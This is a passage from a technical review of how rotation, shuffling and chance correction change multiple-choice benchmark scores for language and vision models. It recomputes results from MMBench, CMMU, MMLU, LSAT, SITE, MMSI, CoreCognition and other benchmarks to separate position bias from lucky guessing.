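| Reasoning | 62.3 | 43.9 | 18.3 | 12.4 |
| Memory | 86.1 | 75.1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |

Across the models, scores fell further on reasoning questions than on memory questions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models guess more on reasoning. They are probably right, but the lower original scores on reasoning already imply it, since a model with more wrong answers normally has more lucky guesses too. InternLM-123B lost about six points beyond what guessing explains on each kind of question, so for this model at least, the extra instability was no worse on reasoning.

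Lucky guesses could also explain at least part of the correlation they report between accuracy and the size of the fall, r = −0.47.

### CMMU and its measure of bias

*CMMU* appeared in the same year as FoundaBench and tested ten models on school questions with images. It applies the strict rule only to its multiple-choice questions, which make up 2,710 of the 3,603 and have three or four options each. In its illustration, the options move one place to the right each time, so 7, 13, 17, 34 becomes 34, 7, 13, 17.

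One of its examples shows the kind of success the rule is meant to catch. Two overlapping squares have areas of 25 and 16, and the task is to find the difference between the areas outside the overlap. The answer is 9, because the overlap cancels out. GPT-4V first got 18, then got 9 by subtracting two wrong areas, and picked the right letter, but it did not answer correctly under all rotations.

The strict score alone doesn't show whether a model favours a letter, so the researchers behind CMMU added a separate measure, which they call BiasRate. It uses only the questions that the model failed. On a question that it passed, the model must have given each letter exactly once, so including those would only dilute the result. For M failed questions with n options each, let S_o be the number of times the model answered with letter o:

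```
P_o      = S_o / (M × n)
BiasRate = variance of P_o over the n letters
```

In the four-question example above, the model failed three questions and so gave 12 answers to them. Suppose 8 were A, 3 were B, 1 was C and none were D. The shares are 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 and 0, and their variance is 0.066. The variance is zero when the model uses all the letters equally and reaches its maximum, 0.1875 for four options, when the model always gives the same letter. A model that picks the same wrong option in every rotation also gets zero, as it should, because that option appears once under each letter.

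*CMMU* reports less bias in stronger models, such as GPT-4V, than in weaker ones. Most models favoured one or two letters, which differed from model to model, but no model favoured D most. The three-option questions may have contributed slightly to this, because they have no option D.

Judging by its percentages, InstructBLIP-13B, one of the weaker models, passed about one of the 2,710 multiple-choice questions, whereas guessing would have passed at least ten. A strong preference for a particular answer letter would explain this, as would replies with no readable letter, since the models had only ten tokens (short pieces of text) in which to answer. GPT-4V passed about 32% of the questions of normal difficulty and 14% of the hard ones.

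### Padding short questions: PEARL

Two benchmarks from 2026 handle questions with fewer than four options in opposite ways. One of them, PSVU-Bench from *PEARL* (Zheng, An et al., 2026), tests whether a model watching a video can learn a name partway through and later answer questions about that person or thing. When a question has only two or three real options, the evaluator fills the empty places with "None", so every question has four places and the model answers it four times.

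The four versions are not rotations. In each one, the right answer trades places with whatever stands at the target letter, and everything else stays where it was. If the question is whether a character is in the scene and the answer is yes, the versions are:

| Right answer at | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | None | None |
| B | No | Yes | None | None |
| C | None | No | Yes | None |
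| D | None | No | None | Yes |

The right answer still appears under each letter once, so guessing evenly among the four letters succeeds 0.4% of the time, compared with 25% with two ordinary rotations. However, "None" is easy to rule out as an answer to a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores the padding and guesses between yes and no in each rotation passes 6.3% of the time.

Swapping also spreads the wrong options unevenly across the letters. "No" is at B in three of the four versions, while a rotation would put it at each letter once. A model that always answered "no" would choose B three times and A once. CMMU's measure would then give it half the maximum bias on this question, although it has no letter preference. Some of this false bias would cancel out over many questions with different starting orders, but the letter counts are harder to interpret than with true rotations.

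Zheng and colleagues also ran Qwen3-VL-8B on the questions without the video. It passed 13.9%, far above the 0.4% expected from guessing letters at random and more than twice the 6.3% expected from guessing between two real options. The model probably rated some answers as more plausible than others and chose them regardless of position. It scored this high even though the benchmark's makers had removed questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could answer in all four versions without the necessary information.

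With the video, the best system scored 61.4% and people scored 93.1%. The system had scored 52.4% before training on 9,000 other questions, each shown in all four rotations. Some of the nine-point gain could therefore come from more consistent answers across rotations rather than a better understanding of the video.

### Asking yes/no questions once: PoVisLE

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduced PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about images from Polish culture and language. Its 855 multiple-choice questions have between two and eight options, and each counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation. The model answers the 868 yes/no questions and 643 open-ended questions once each.

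The overall score is the average of the scores for the three formats, and so is the chance level:

```
(0.38 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 16.79%
```

Nearly all of it comes from the yes/no questions. If the evaluator had also asked those in two orders, the chance level would be about 8.5%. With four padded places, it would be about 0.3%.

Kołos and colleagues found that every model scored highest on yes/no questions. Correcting for guessing removes much of that lead. The correction subtracts the chance level from the score, then divides the result by 100% minus the chance level.

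| Model | Yes/no, % | Multiple choice, % | Yes/no, corrected | Multiple choice, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 83.9 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.5 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7 | 62.5 | 57.4 | 62.4 |

The raw scores are just as misleading when the model can't see the image. Qwen3.5-397B then scores 54.2% on yes/no questions, which is close to chance, and 29.1% on multiple choice, which is more than 70 times the chance level.

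In another run, Kołos and colleagues showed the models the image and the options but not the question. Qwen3.5-397B still passed 56.0% of the multiple-choice questions under all rotations, and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 53.0%. The options often revealed the question, or only one of them suited the image. Kołos and colleagues acknowledge that rotation does not fully solve this problem.

### What "circular" no longer tells the reader

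All these benchmarks use rotation or something close to it, but their scores start from different chance levels:

| Benchmark | Questions asked in several orders | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench | All, once per option | 2.0% |
| FoundaBench | All, four times | 0.4% |
| CMMU, multiple-choice part | All, once per option | 0.4% to 3.7% |
| PSVU-Bench | All, four times after padding | 0.4%, or up to 6.3% if the model ignores the padding |
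| PoVisLE, overall | Multiple choice only | 16.8% |

A score of 20% is thus barely better than guessing on PoVisLE, but on FoundaBench it means the model knows roughly a fifth of the answers. "Circular" is ambiguous even within one toolkit, since the four-question example gave 56% for `acc_circular` and 25% for `perf_circular`.

Correcting for chance does not make the scores fully comparable, because the number of trials also affects the scores of models that usually answer correctly. The table shows the expected score on a question with two real options for two kinds of guesser and for a model that has an independent 90% chance of being right on each trial.

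| Treatment of a two-option question | Trials | Guesses among all places, % | Guesses between the real options, % | Right nine times in ten, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked once, as for yes/no in PoVisLE | 1 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Two rotations, as in MMBench | 2 | 25 | 25 | 81 |
| Padded to four places, as in PSVU-Bench | 4 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 66 |

The score of the model in the last column falls 24 points from the first treatment to the third, although the model itself is the same. A model that answers yes to every question gets the same score under all three treatments, which is 50% if half the correct answers are yes.

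## MMLU with reshuffled answers, and newer language models under the same test

MMLU has nearly 14,000 questions, so asking each one in all 24 orders would take more than 300,000 prompts per model. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) instead made two copies of the benchmark, randomly reordering each question's options but leaving the labels A to D in place. They tested ten open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the original and both copies. The models date from 2024 or earlier and have long been surpassed.

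### Right before and after the shuffle

A question counts if the model answers it correctly in the original order and again in a reshuffled copy. For N questions and M copies, the score is

```
joint score = (1/N) Σ_i (1/M) Σ_j V_0(i) × V_j(i)
```

V_0(i) is 1 if the model gets question i right in the original order and 0 otherwise, and V_j(i) is defined the same way for copy j. With two copies, a question earns 1 if the model is right all three times and 0.5 if it is right in the original and one copy. It earns 0 if the model is wrong in the original.

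Like the all-rotations score, the joint score can't exceed the original one, so lucky guesses again need subtracting. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, then

```
original accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4
joint score       = k + (1 − k)/16
fall              = (1/4) × (1 − original accuracy)
```

Such a model's accuracy falls by a quarter of its error rate. The last column of the table gives that figure for each of the ten models.

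| Model | Original, % | Joint score, % | Fall, points | Relative fall, % | Fall expected from even guessing, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9 | 72.4 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Yi-34B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 60.7 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4 | 60.9 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
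| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 46.5 | 12.8 | 21.6 | 10.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 14.9 | 27.2 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 13.7 | 26.5 | 12.1 |

The paper's "% Drop" is the relative fall, or the points lost divided by the original score. Gemma fell 13.7 percentage points from 51.7%, a relative fall of 26.5%. The relative figure makes weak models look worse because they lose more points and also start from a lower score. Gemma's fall is 2.7 times that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct in points, but more than four times in relative terms.

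Scores fell by 9.9 points on average, and uniform guessing accounts for 8.1 of them. Most of the loss therefore doesn't need the explanation Gupta and colleagues give, that the models are not robust to a change of order. The two Llama-3 Instruct models fell almost exactly as far as expected from uniform guessing. Falcon exceeded the expected fall by the most, 3.6 points.

Guessing also explains most of the larger fall that the paper reports on problem-solving subjects, such as high school mathematics. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 72.1% to 64.5% on these subjects, and Gemma from 38.9% to 22.2%. The average fall across the ten models was 13.5 points, but the models also made more errors on these subjects before the answers were reshuffled. The part of the fall that guessing doesn't explain is 2.4 points on these subjects, only slightly more than the 1.8 points on all of MMLU.

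Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 31.4% to 7.1% on the moral scenarios subject, the most striking result in the paper. A model that picked letters without regard to content would fall from 31.4% to 7.9%, because a random reshuffle would leave its letter correct on a quarter of the questions it had gotten right. So Mistral probably knew almost none of these answers, and its original score came from luck and the answer key.

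### What a random reshuffle lets through

A random reshuffle leaves the right answer at its old letter in 6 of the 24 orders. A model that always answers A is right on a quarter of a balanced test, and on a quarter of those questions the right answer is still at A after the shuffle. Its joint score is therefore 1/16, or 6.3%, the same as for a model that guesses evenly. Under four rotations, the model that always answers A would score zero. Gupta and colleagues ran each model three times, so full rotation would have needed only one more run.

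One fix is to shuffle the options so that the right answer always changes position. Robinson and Wingate (2022) called this a strong shuffle in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. The table compares the three methods on questions that a model cannot answer. In the last row, the model narrows the options to two and picks whichever comes first.

| On a question it does not know, the model | Random reshuffle, % | Strong shuffle, % | Four rotations, % |
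| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always says A | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| guesses evenly among four options | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| narrows to two and takes the earlier | 25 | 20 | 0 |

The strong shuffle catches a model that always gives the same letter, but it does little to correct for partial knowledge or luck. Robinson and Wingate used it to measure overall accuracy. OpenAI's Codex scored 81.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 82.2% after the strong shuffle. Its answers could still have changed from right to wrong on many questions and from wrong to right on many others.

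### Options that stood in a logical order

Shuffling may also make a question harder. While looking into the subjects with the largest falls, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU questions listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, 0. Guides to writing tests recommend this because a jumbled list may make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. Gupta and colleagues suggest models may benefit from the order in the same way. They don't explain how they judged lists of words or sentences, which have no obvious sequence, so the 95% is hard to interpret outside the numerical subjects.

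If the suggestion is right, shuffling changes both the position of the right answer and whether the numbers are in order. Only 2 of the 24 possible orders of four numbers are ascending or descending. Rotation disturbs the list less because it breaks the sequence in only one place. The joint score can't separate the two effects, but for the two Llama-3 Instruct models, little is left to explain after subtracting the effect of guessing. Comparing plain accuracy on sorted and shuffled numerical questions, with the right answer equally often at each letter in both sets, would show whether the suggestion is right.

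Some answer options refer to other options by letter or position. "Both B and D are correct" becomes false when other answers move to B and D, and Robinson and Wingate expected such questions to lower scores slightly. "All of the above" reads oddly at the top of a list, though its intended meaning is still clear. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found options of this kind in 78 of 1,140 sampled MMLU questions. That option was the correct answer in 41 of the 78, and it was at D in 37 of those 41. A rotation score on MMLU therefore includes some questions that rotation has made wrong or confusing.

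### Reasoning models on the LSAT

Shuffling the options lowers newer models' scores much less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave the Law School Admission Test, the American entrance exam for law schools, to eight models that reason before answering. Each question has five options. The main comparison uses 1,037 questions from ten older tests, each asked with its options in the original order and in one random order.

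Ku counts the questions that each model got right in only one of the two orders. Subtracting the questions a model got right only in the original order from its original score gives a joint score, which counts only the questions it got right in both orders. Gupta and colleagues' measure is of the same kind but uses two shuffled copies instead of one.

| Model | Original, % | Reshuffled, % | Right only in original | Right only in reshuffle | Joint score, % |
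| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 3 | 2 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 98.5 | 4 | 3 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 5 | 6 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 14 | 11 | 96.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.0 | 17 | 15 | 95.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 32 | 32 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 130 | 129 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 150 | 158 | 42.2 |

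The six larger models changed between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and the two small ones on 25% and 30%. These counts exclude switches from one wrong answer to another. If a model guessed evenly among the five options when it didn't know the answer, its score would drop by a fifth of its error rate. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude lost about that much, but the 7B model lost 14.5 points, compared with the 8.7 expected from even guessing.

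A model that always picks the same letter can gain about as many questions as it loses when the answers are shuffled. If it answered A to all 1,037 questions, it would get about 207 right in each order, assuming a balanced key. It would lose about 166 of them in the shuffle and gain about 166 others. Ku's finding that the small models gained about as many questions as they lost therefore doesn't show, as Ku concludes, that their changes were random and not driven by position. For the same reason, equal accuracy before and after a shuffle can't rule out a letter preference.

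Ku's better evidence is that no model's answers departed significantly from an even spread over A to E. With 1,037 answers, the test would usually detect a rise in one letter's share from 20% to 24%. The small models also changed their answers without any shuffling. The 7B model gave the same answer in all five repeated runs on only 35% of the questions. Random variation is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the churn, though the symmetry doesn't prove it.

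### The right answer at each letter in turn

When answers are shuffled, the gains and losses from a model's preference for a letter can cancel out. To prevent this, Li and colleagues' 2026 study of position bias put the right answer at each letter in turn, which took 56,168 prompts for each model and prompt style. The table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest accuracy across the letters, for models that answer without an extended thinking phase.

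| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The results support this when the models reason step by step, but less clearly when they answer directly, where Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. The prompt matters about as much as the model. Adding five solved examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 points to 10.1. Li and colleagues suspect that an uneven mix of answer letters in the examples can bias the model.

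GPT-5.2 is the only model that does not benefit from reasoning, and its largest gap is in the last column. The paper does not explain that figure.

A model with a small gap in English can also have a large one in another language. With step-by-step prompts, Qwen3-32B's gap is 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, while Qwen3-30B's is 3.4 in English and 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4's gap is at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested. The non-English runs used 25 questions per subject, about 1,400 at each letter, so differences of a point or two in those runs could easily be noise, but a gap of 27 points is far too large to be explained that way.

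### Changes that accuracy does not show

Even the fixed-letter gap is a net figure. It is zero if moving the right answer from A to B makes a model get some questions wrong and the same number of others right. The flip rate includes both kinds of change, and it remains well above zero in recent models.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models on questions from three benchmarks, with each question's options in six orders. The answer changed at least once on 9% of questions for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 79% for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-VL. Some of these changes would probably have happened even if the options had stayed in the same order.

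In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested two other small models. They read each model's preferred letter directly from its output probabilities, so random sampling did not affect the results. Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer under at least one of eight answer orders on 77% of questions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so on 55%.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) tests more recent models on harder questions. The paper is mainly about Jev, a system that chooses directly among supplied options instead of writing an answer, but it also tests six general language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 1,700 questions cover graduate-level subjects and law exams, and each has 4 to 32 options. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse order and in six random orders, with reasoning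 kept low where it could be adjusted.

Unlike in rotation, each option kept its own label when it moved, so an option labelled C was still C at the top of the list. The experiment therefore tests the effect of list order, but not the effect of changing an answer's letter.

The six models scored between about 56% and 72%, and no model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points across the eight orders. Individual answers varied much more. Reversing the order changed GPT-6.1-sol's answer on a tenth of the questions but raised its accuracy by only a third of a point. It went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52.

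Of the questions each model first answered correctly, GPT-6.1-sol missed 11% in at least one of the eight orders, and GLM-5.3-Flash missed 48%. GPT-6.1-sol answered about 71% of all questions correctly in the original order and about 63.5% correctly in all eight. Repeated requests in a single order produced most of the same changes, so option order explains only part of the difference. Reordering raised the share of questions with changed answers by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points for the six language models, but by about 26 points for Jev.

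Some consistent answers were wrong. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer in all eight orders on 80.9% of the questions, and 78.5% of those answers were correct. It therefore gave the same wrong answer every time on about one question in six.

Recent models can still give unstable answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, models lost between 3.3% (GPT-6.1-sol) and 44.9% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of their initially correct answers.

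### Tamba's argument that high scores hide the bias

The falls and gaps mostly shrink as models improve, but Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, warns against reading this as progress. Tamba tested gpt-4o-mini, claude-haiku-4-5, gemini-2.5-flash and grok-3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, showing each question in all 24 orders of its four answer options. The test took 24,000 calls. Tamba committed to the predictions by publishing a hash of them before seeing half the data.

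A chi-squared test, which checks whether results differ across answer positions by more than chance, found position bias only in models with accuracy between roughly 60% and 95%. Within that range, some weaker models became steadily less accurate as the right answer moved from A to D, and others dropped only at D. Tamba argues that above the range, models make too few errors for the test to detect bias. Every frontier model scores above it on standard MMLU, so the lack of a signal there should count as "not measurable, not unbiased".

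*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) attributes order sensitivity to a combination of the model's uncertainty among its top choices and its preference for some positions. On this account, the preference has no effect when the model knows the answer. In Song and colleagues' comparison of eight systems, GPT-6.1-sol later missed 11% of all the questions it had first answered correctly, but only 1.6% of the 487 that all eight systems had first answered correctly. An easy benchmark would therefore have made the same model look almost perfectly stable.

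The 95% limit is less convincing as a general rule, because it depends on the number of questions. If Tamba divided the calls evenly, each model answered 50 questions per subject. At 95% accuracy, that leaves only about two or three questions' worth of errors in which to find a pattern. Li and colleagues had about 14,000 questions at each letter, which puts the standard error of each accuracy at about 0.3 points or less for any model scoring above 80%. GPT-5.2's gaps are far larger than that, so MMLU can reveal bias in a frontier model, even though it should be too easy to do so by Tamba's account.

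A high score also limits how much a preference for certain letters can affect accuracy. If accuracy averaged over the K possible letters for the correct answer is a, the gap between the best and worst letter can't exceed K(1 − a), because accuracy for any letter can't exceed 100%. On a four-option test, the gap could be as large as 20 points at 95% average accuracy, but at most 4 points at 99%.

Hanna and Feng tested GPT-4.1 mini on all 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions under every rotation. It scored 95.8%, so its accuracy could have varied by up to about 17 points depending on which letter held the correct answer. The standard deviation across the four letters was 0.18 points, which means a gap of about half a point at most. The model still changed its answer on 6.1% of the questions. On their MMLU sample, it scored 81.8% and changed its answer on 20.3% of the questions, and the standard deviation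 was 2.02 points.

"Not measurable" combines two questions, whether a letter preference distorted GPT-4.1 mini's score on ARC-Challenge and whether the model would favour a letter if it were uncertain. Letter preference made almost no difference to the score. ARC-Challenge is a poor test of the second question because the model is nearly always certain of its answers there.

The lower end of the band isn't a general limit either, since a model can score far below 60% and still have an obvious bias. Khan and colleagues stored the weights of Qwen3-0.6B at only three bits each, which reduced its accuracy to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. Its letter preference was then extreme, and 62% of its answers would have had to move to another letter to spread them evenly, out of a maximum of 75%. Tamba's claim about low scores concerns differences between subjects, so both results can be right.

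The LSAT results give some reason to think that reasoning models actually have weaker letter preferences. DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 63.2%, just inside Tamba's band. It got hundreds of questions wrong, where a preference could have shown, but its answers were still spread almost evenly across the letters. QwQ-32B scored 93.2%, also inside the band, and had no significant skew. Both results make a hidden preference in larger reasoning models less likely, though neither proves anything about GPT-5.

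A more direct check would give current models questions that they often get wrong. Song and colleagues' questions are hard enough, since even GPT-6.1-sol scores only about 71%, but their random orders don't put each answer in every position equally often, and the labels move with the answers. Rotating each question's answers through every position, with the labels fixed in place, would show whether the model favours a letter when it doesn't know the answer.

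## GPT-5 on spatial tests: one order, an average over rotations, or all rotations

Spatial questions suit this kind of check because strong models still get many of them wrong. In 2025, Cai and colleagues at SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University ran GPT-5 and its two smaller versions on three benchmarks. They scored each model on the original option order, on its average over rotations, and on whether it answered a question correctly in every rotation. OpenAI released these models in August 2025 and has since released stronger ones.

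MMSI has about 1,000 four-option questions, written by experts, that require a model to combine several images. SITE (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has 8,068 questions about images and videos, with two to six options. CoreCognition, from *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, has 1,503 questions with two to four options. They test abilities that people acquire in childhood, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists.

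| Benchmark | Model | One order, % | Average over rotations, % | All rotations, % | Fall to the average | Further fall to all rotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SITE | GPT-5 | 80.09 | 78.30 | 72.43 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| SITE | GPT-5-mini | 75.94 | 69.07 | 58.30 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| SITE | GPT-5-nano | 71.02 | 61.51 | 47.96 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| MMSI | GPT-5 | 41.86 | 41.37 | 26.14 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
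| MMSI | GPT-5-mini | 33.13 | 32.24 | 13.80 | 0.9 | 18.4 |
| MMSI | GPT-5-nano | 31.29 | 29.20 | 9.76 | 2.1 | 19.4 |
| CoreCognition | GPT-5 | 86.60 | 87.88 | 83.42 | −1.3 | 4.5 |
| CoreCognition | GPT-5-mini | 80.20 | 79.78 | 71.35 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| CoreCognition | GPT-5-nano | 72.28 | 72.43 | 66.81 | −0.2 | 5.6 |

The SITE rows leave out the questions that require matching several views of a scene, because rotating so many of them would have taken too long. These are among the hardest questions in the benchmark, and eight of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below 10% on them after a correction for guessing. The full benchmark would probably show larger drops in score, since models guess more on hard questions.

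### What the middle figure adds

GPT-5-nano scores 23.1 points lower on SITE and 21.5 points lower on MMSI when it must answer correctly in all rotations rather than just the original order. On SITE, averaging over rotations lowers the score by 9.5 points. The original order seems to have suited the model, perhaps because the letters it favours happened to match the answer key. On MMSI, averaging lowers the score by only about 2 points, and nearly all of the loss comes from questions the model answered correctly in some rotations and incorrectly in others.

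SITE's mix of option counts complicates this reading. About 62% of its questions have four options, 20% have two, and the rest have three, five or six. When every rotation counts as a separate question, the two-option questions drop from a fifth of the score to about a tenth. If a model scored 20 points higher on them than on the rest, its average would fall by a little under 2 points even if it had no preference for any letter. That could explain GPT-5's 1.8-point fall, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-5-nano's fall of 9.5 points.

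On CoreCognition, GPT-5's average is 1.3 points higher than its one-order score. Cai and colleagues attribute such rises to the same weighting, because some of the questions with more options are easy, but a rise this small on 1,503 questions could also be noise. The weighting may also explain why their evaluation gives the chance level for CoreCognition as 37.7% in one place and 33.9% in another. If 47% of the questions had two options, 11% three and 42% four, guessing would score an average of 37.7% in one order and 33.9% when each rotation counts separately. Averaging within each question first, and then across questions, would give every question equal weight.

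The average also helps show how the models do on questions they fail. GPT-5 failed 73.9% of the MMSI questions under the strict rule, and the two rotation scores imply that it still answered 20.6% of the rotations of those questions correctly. The figure is 21.4% for GPT-5-mini and 21.5% for GPT-5-nano. All three are slightly below the 24.7% that a model picking letters evenly at random would get on the questions it failed. GPT-5 may have answered some questions correctly in three orders and missed them in the fourth, but it must have missed enough others in every order to offset them.

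### The case for the strict score

Liu and colleagues require a correct answer in every rotation because this removes most of the credit for guessing and widens the gaps between models. The GPT-5 results support both claims. On MMSI, GPT-5 leads GPT-5-nano by 10.6 points when options appear in one order, 12.2 when scores are averaged over rotations, and 16.4 when every rotation must be answered correctly.

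The wider gap matters most for the two smaller models. GPT-5-mini leads GPT-5-nano on MMSI by 1.8 points when the options appear in one order. With about 1,000 questions, the standard error of this difference is about 2.1 points (treating the two sets of answers as independent), so the lead could easily be chance. Under all rotations, the lead is 4.0 points and the standard error is about 1.4.

However, removing the credit for guessing is enough to produce most of the widening, even without requiring a correct answer in every rotation. As on MMBench, it widens every gap by about a third. Applied to the rotation averages, it raises GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-nano from 12.2 points to 16.2, almost the same as under the strict rule.

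### The case for averaging

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* averages over rotations because requiring a correct answer in every rotation makes the chance level extremely low and penalises questions with many options. The chance level matters because the paper compares abilities by dividing a model's accuracy on each one by the chance level for that ability. It does this because some of its 12 abilities have more true/false questions than others.

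Suppose a model scores 60% on one ability tested only with two-option questions and 60% on another tested only with four-option questions. If these are rotation averages, the scores are 1.2 and 2.4 times chance. If they are strict scores, the chance levels are 25% and 0.39%, so the scores are 2.4 and 154 times chance. Comparing these ratios would then mostly reflect the number of options.

This is a good reason not to divide strict scores by the chance level, but subtracting that level works well when it is close to zero. The second objection is harder to answer, because a model that is right nine times in ten, independently in each order, passes 81% of two-option questions but only 53% of six-option ones. The average over rotations, once corrected for guessing, doesn't fall in this way as options are added, so it is better for comparing abilities tested with different numbers of options.

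### The case for asking once

Cai and colleagues asked most questions once, in a single option order. Testing one model this way on their eight benchmarks takes about 24,000 questions, 31,000 images and 4,500 videos, and the whole evaluation used more than ten billion tokens. Using all rotations multiplies the number of runs by the number of options. The team also found that rankings were broadly consistent between one order and all rotations, and concluded that one order is enough for a fair comparison.

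The argument that rotation takes too much compute is strongest for long videos and for averages, which need every rotation. A strict score can take much less compute on a hard test, because the evaluator can stop at the first wrong answer. Based on their MMSI scores, GPT-5 would need an average of 1.9 to 2.3 passes per question, and GPT-5-nano 1.5 to 1.9. CoreCognition rotated the options for 230 models despite the extra compute, though its benchmark is small.

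The ranking argument rests on three models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which rank in that order on every benchmark under every rule. But they are three sizes of one developer's model, and most people would have guessed their ranking. The comparison can't show whether the scoring rule changes the ranking of models with closer scores. Using MMSI's own prompt and one option order, Cai and colleagues measured 38.3% for Seed-1.6, 38.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.8% for Grok 4. On SITE, GPT-5-nano's score fell 7.7 points more than GPT-5's when scoring moved from one order to the average. A much smaller difference in how option order affects Seed-1.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 could change their ranking on MMSI. In MMBench's comparison of 21 models, the strict rule did change which one came first.

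Answer position can also affect some developers' models much more than others. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, tested nine small open vision models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about where one object is relative to another. They asked each question with its two, three or four options in every possible order. For each model family, they divided the accuracy with the right answer in the worst position by the accuracy with it in the best.

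| Family | Models | Worst position divided by best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 3 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| InternVL | 2 | at least 0.85 with two options, as low as 0.56 with three or four |
| Qwen | 4 | at least 0.85 |

The ranges cover six sets of images. At a ratio of 0.33, a family that was right 90% of the time in its best position would be right 30% of the time in its worst. The LLaVA models always did best when the right answer came first, so an answer key with too many As would give them an advantage over Qwen. Ma and colleagues averaged the accuracies within each family before dividing, so opposite position biases in individual models could cancel out. Qwen's ratios may therefore not hold for each of its four models.

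These models are much weaker than GPT-5, and the LLaVA ones are old. Their results make it risky to extend a finding about three GPT-5 models to a leaderboard that includes small open models from several families, but they don't show that GPT-5's rank is wrong.

### Ranking a model and stating what it can do

The choice of score matters for judging what models can do, even when it doesn't change their ranking. GPT-5-nano scores 31.3% on MMSI when each question is asked in one option order, but it answers fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly in every rotation. GPT-5 ranks first under each scoring rule, but its score falls from 41.9% to 26.1%.

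Comparisons with people can also depend on the scoring rule. Cai and colleagues list human accuracy on CoreCognition as 87.0%. GPT-5 scores 86.6% in one order, 87.9% averaged over rotations, and 83.4% when it must be right under all rotations. To say that GPT-5 matches people on this benchmark, a researcher would have to choose a rule first, and ideally test people on the same rotations. On MMSI the choice hardly matters, because people score 97.2%, far above GPT-5 under any of the rules.

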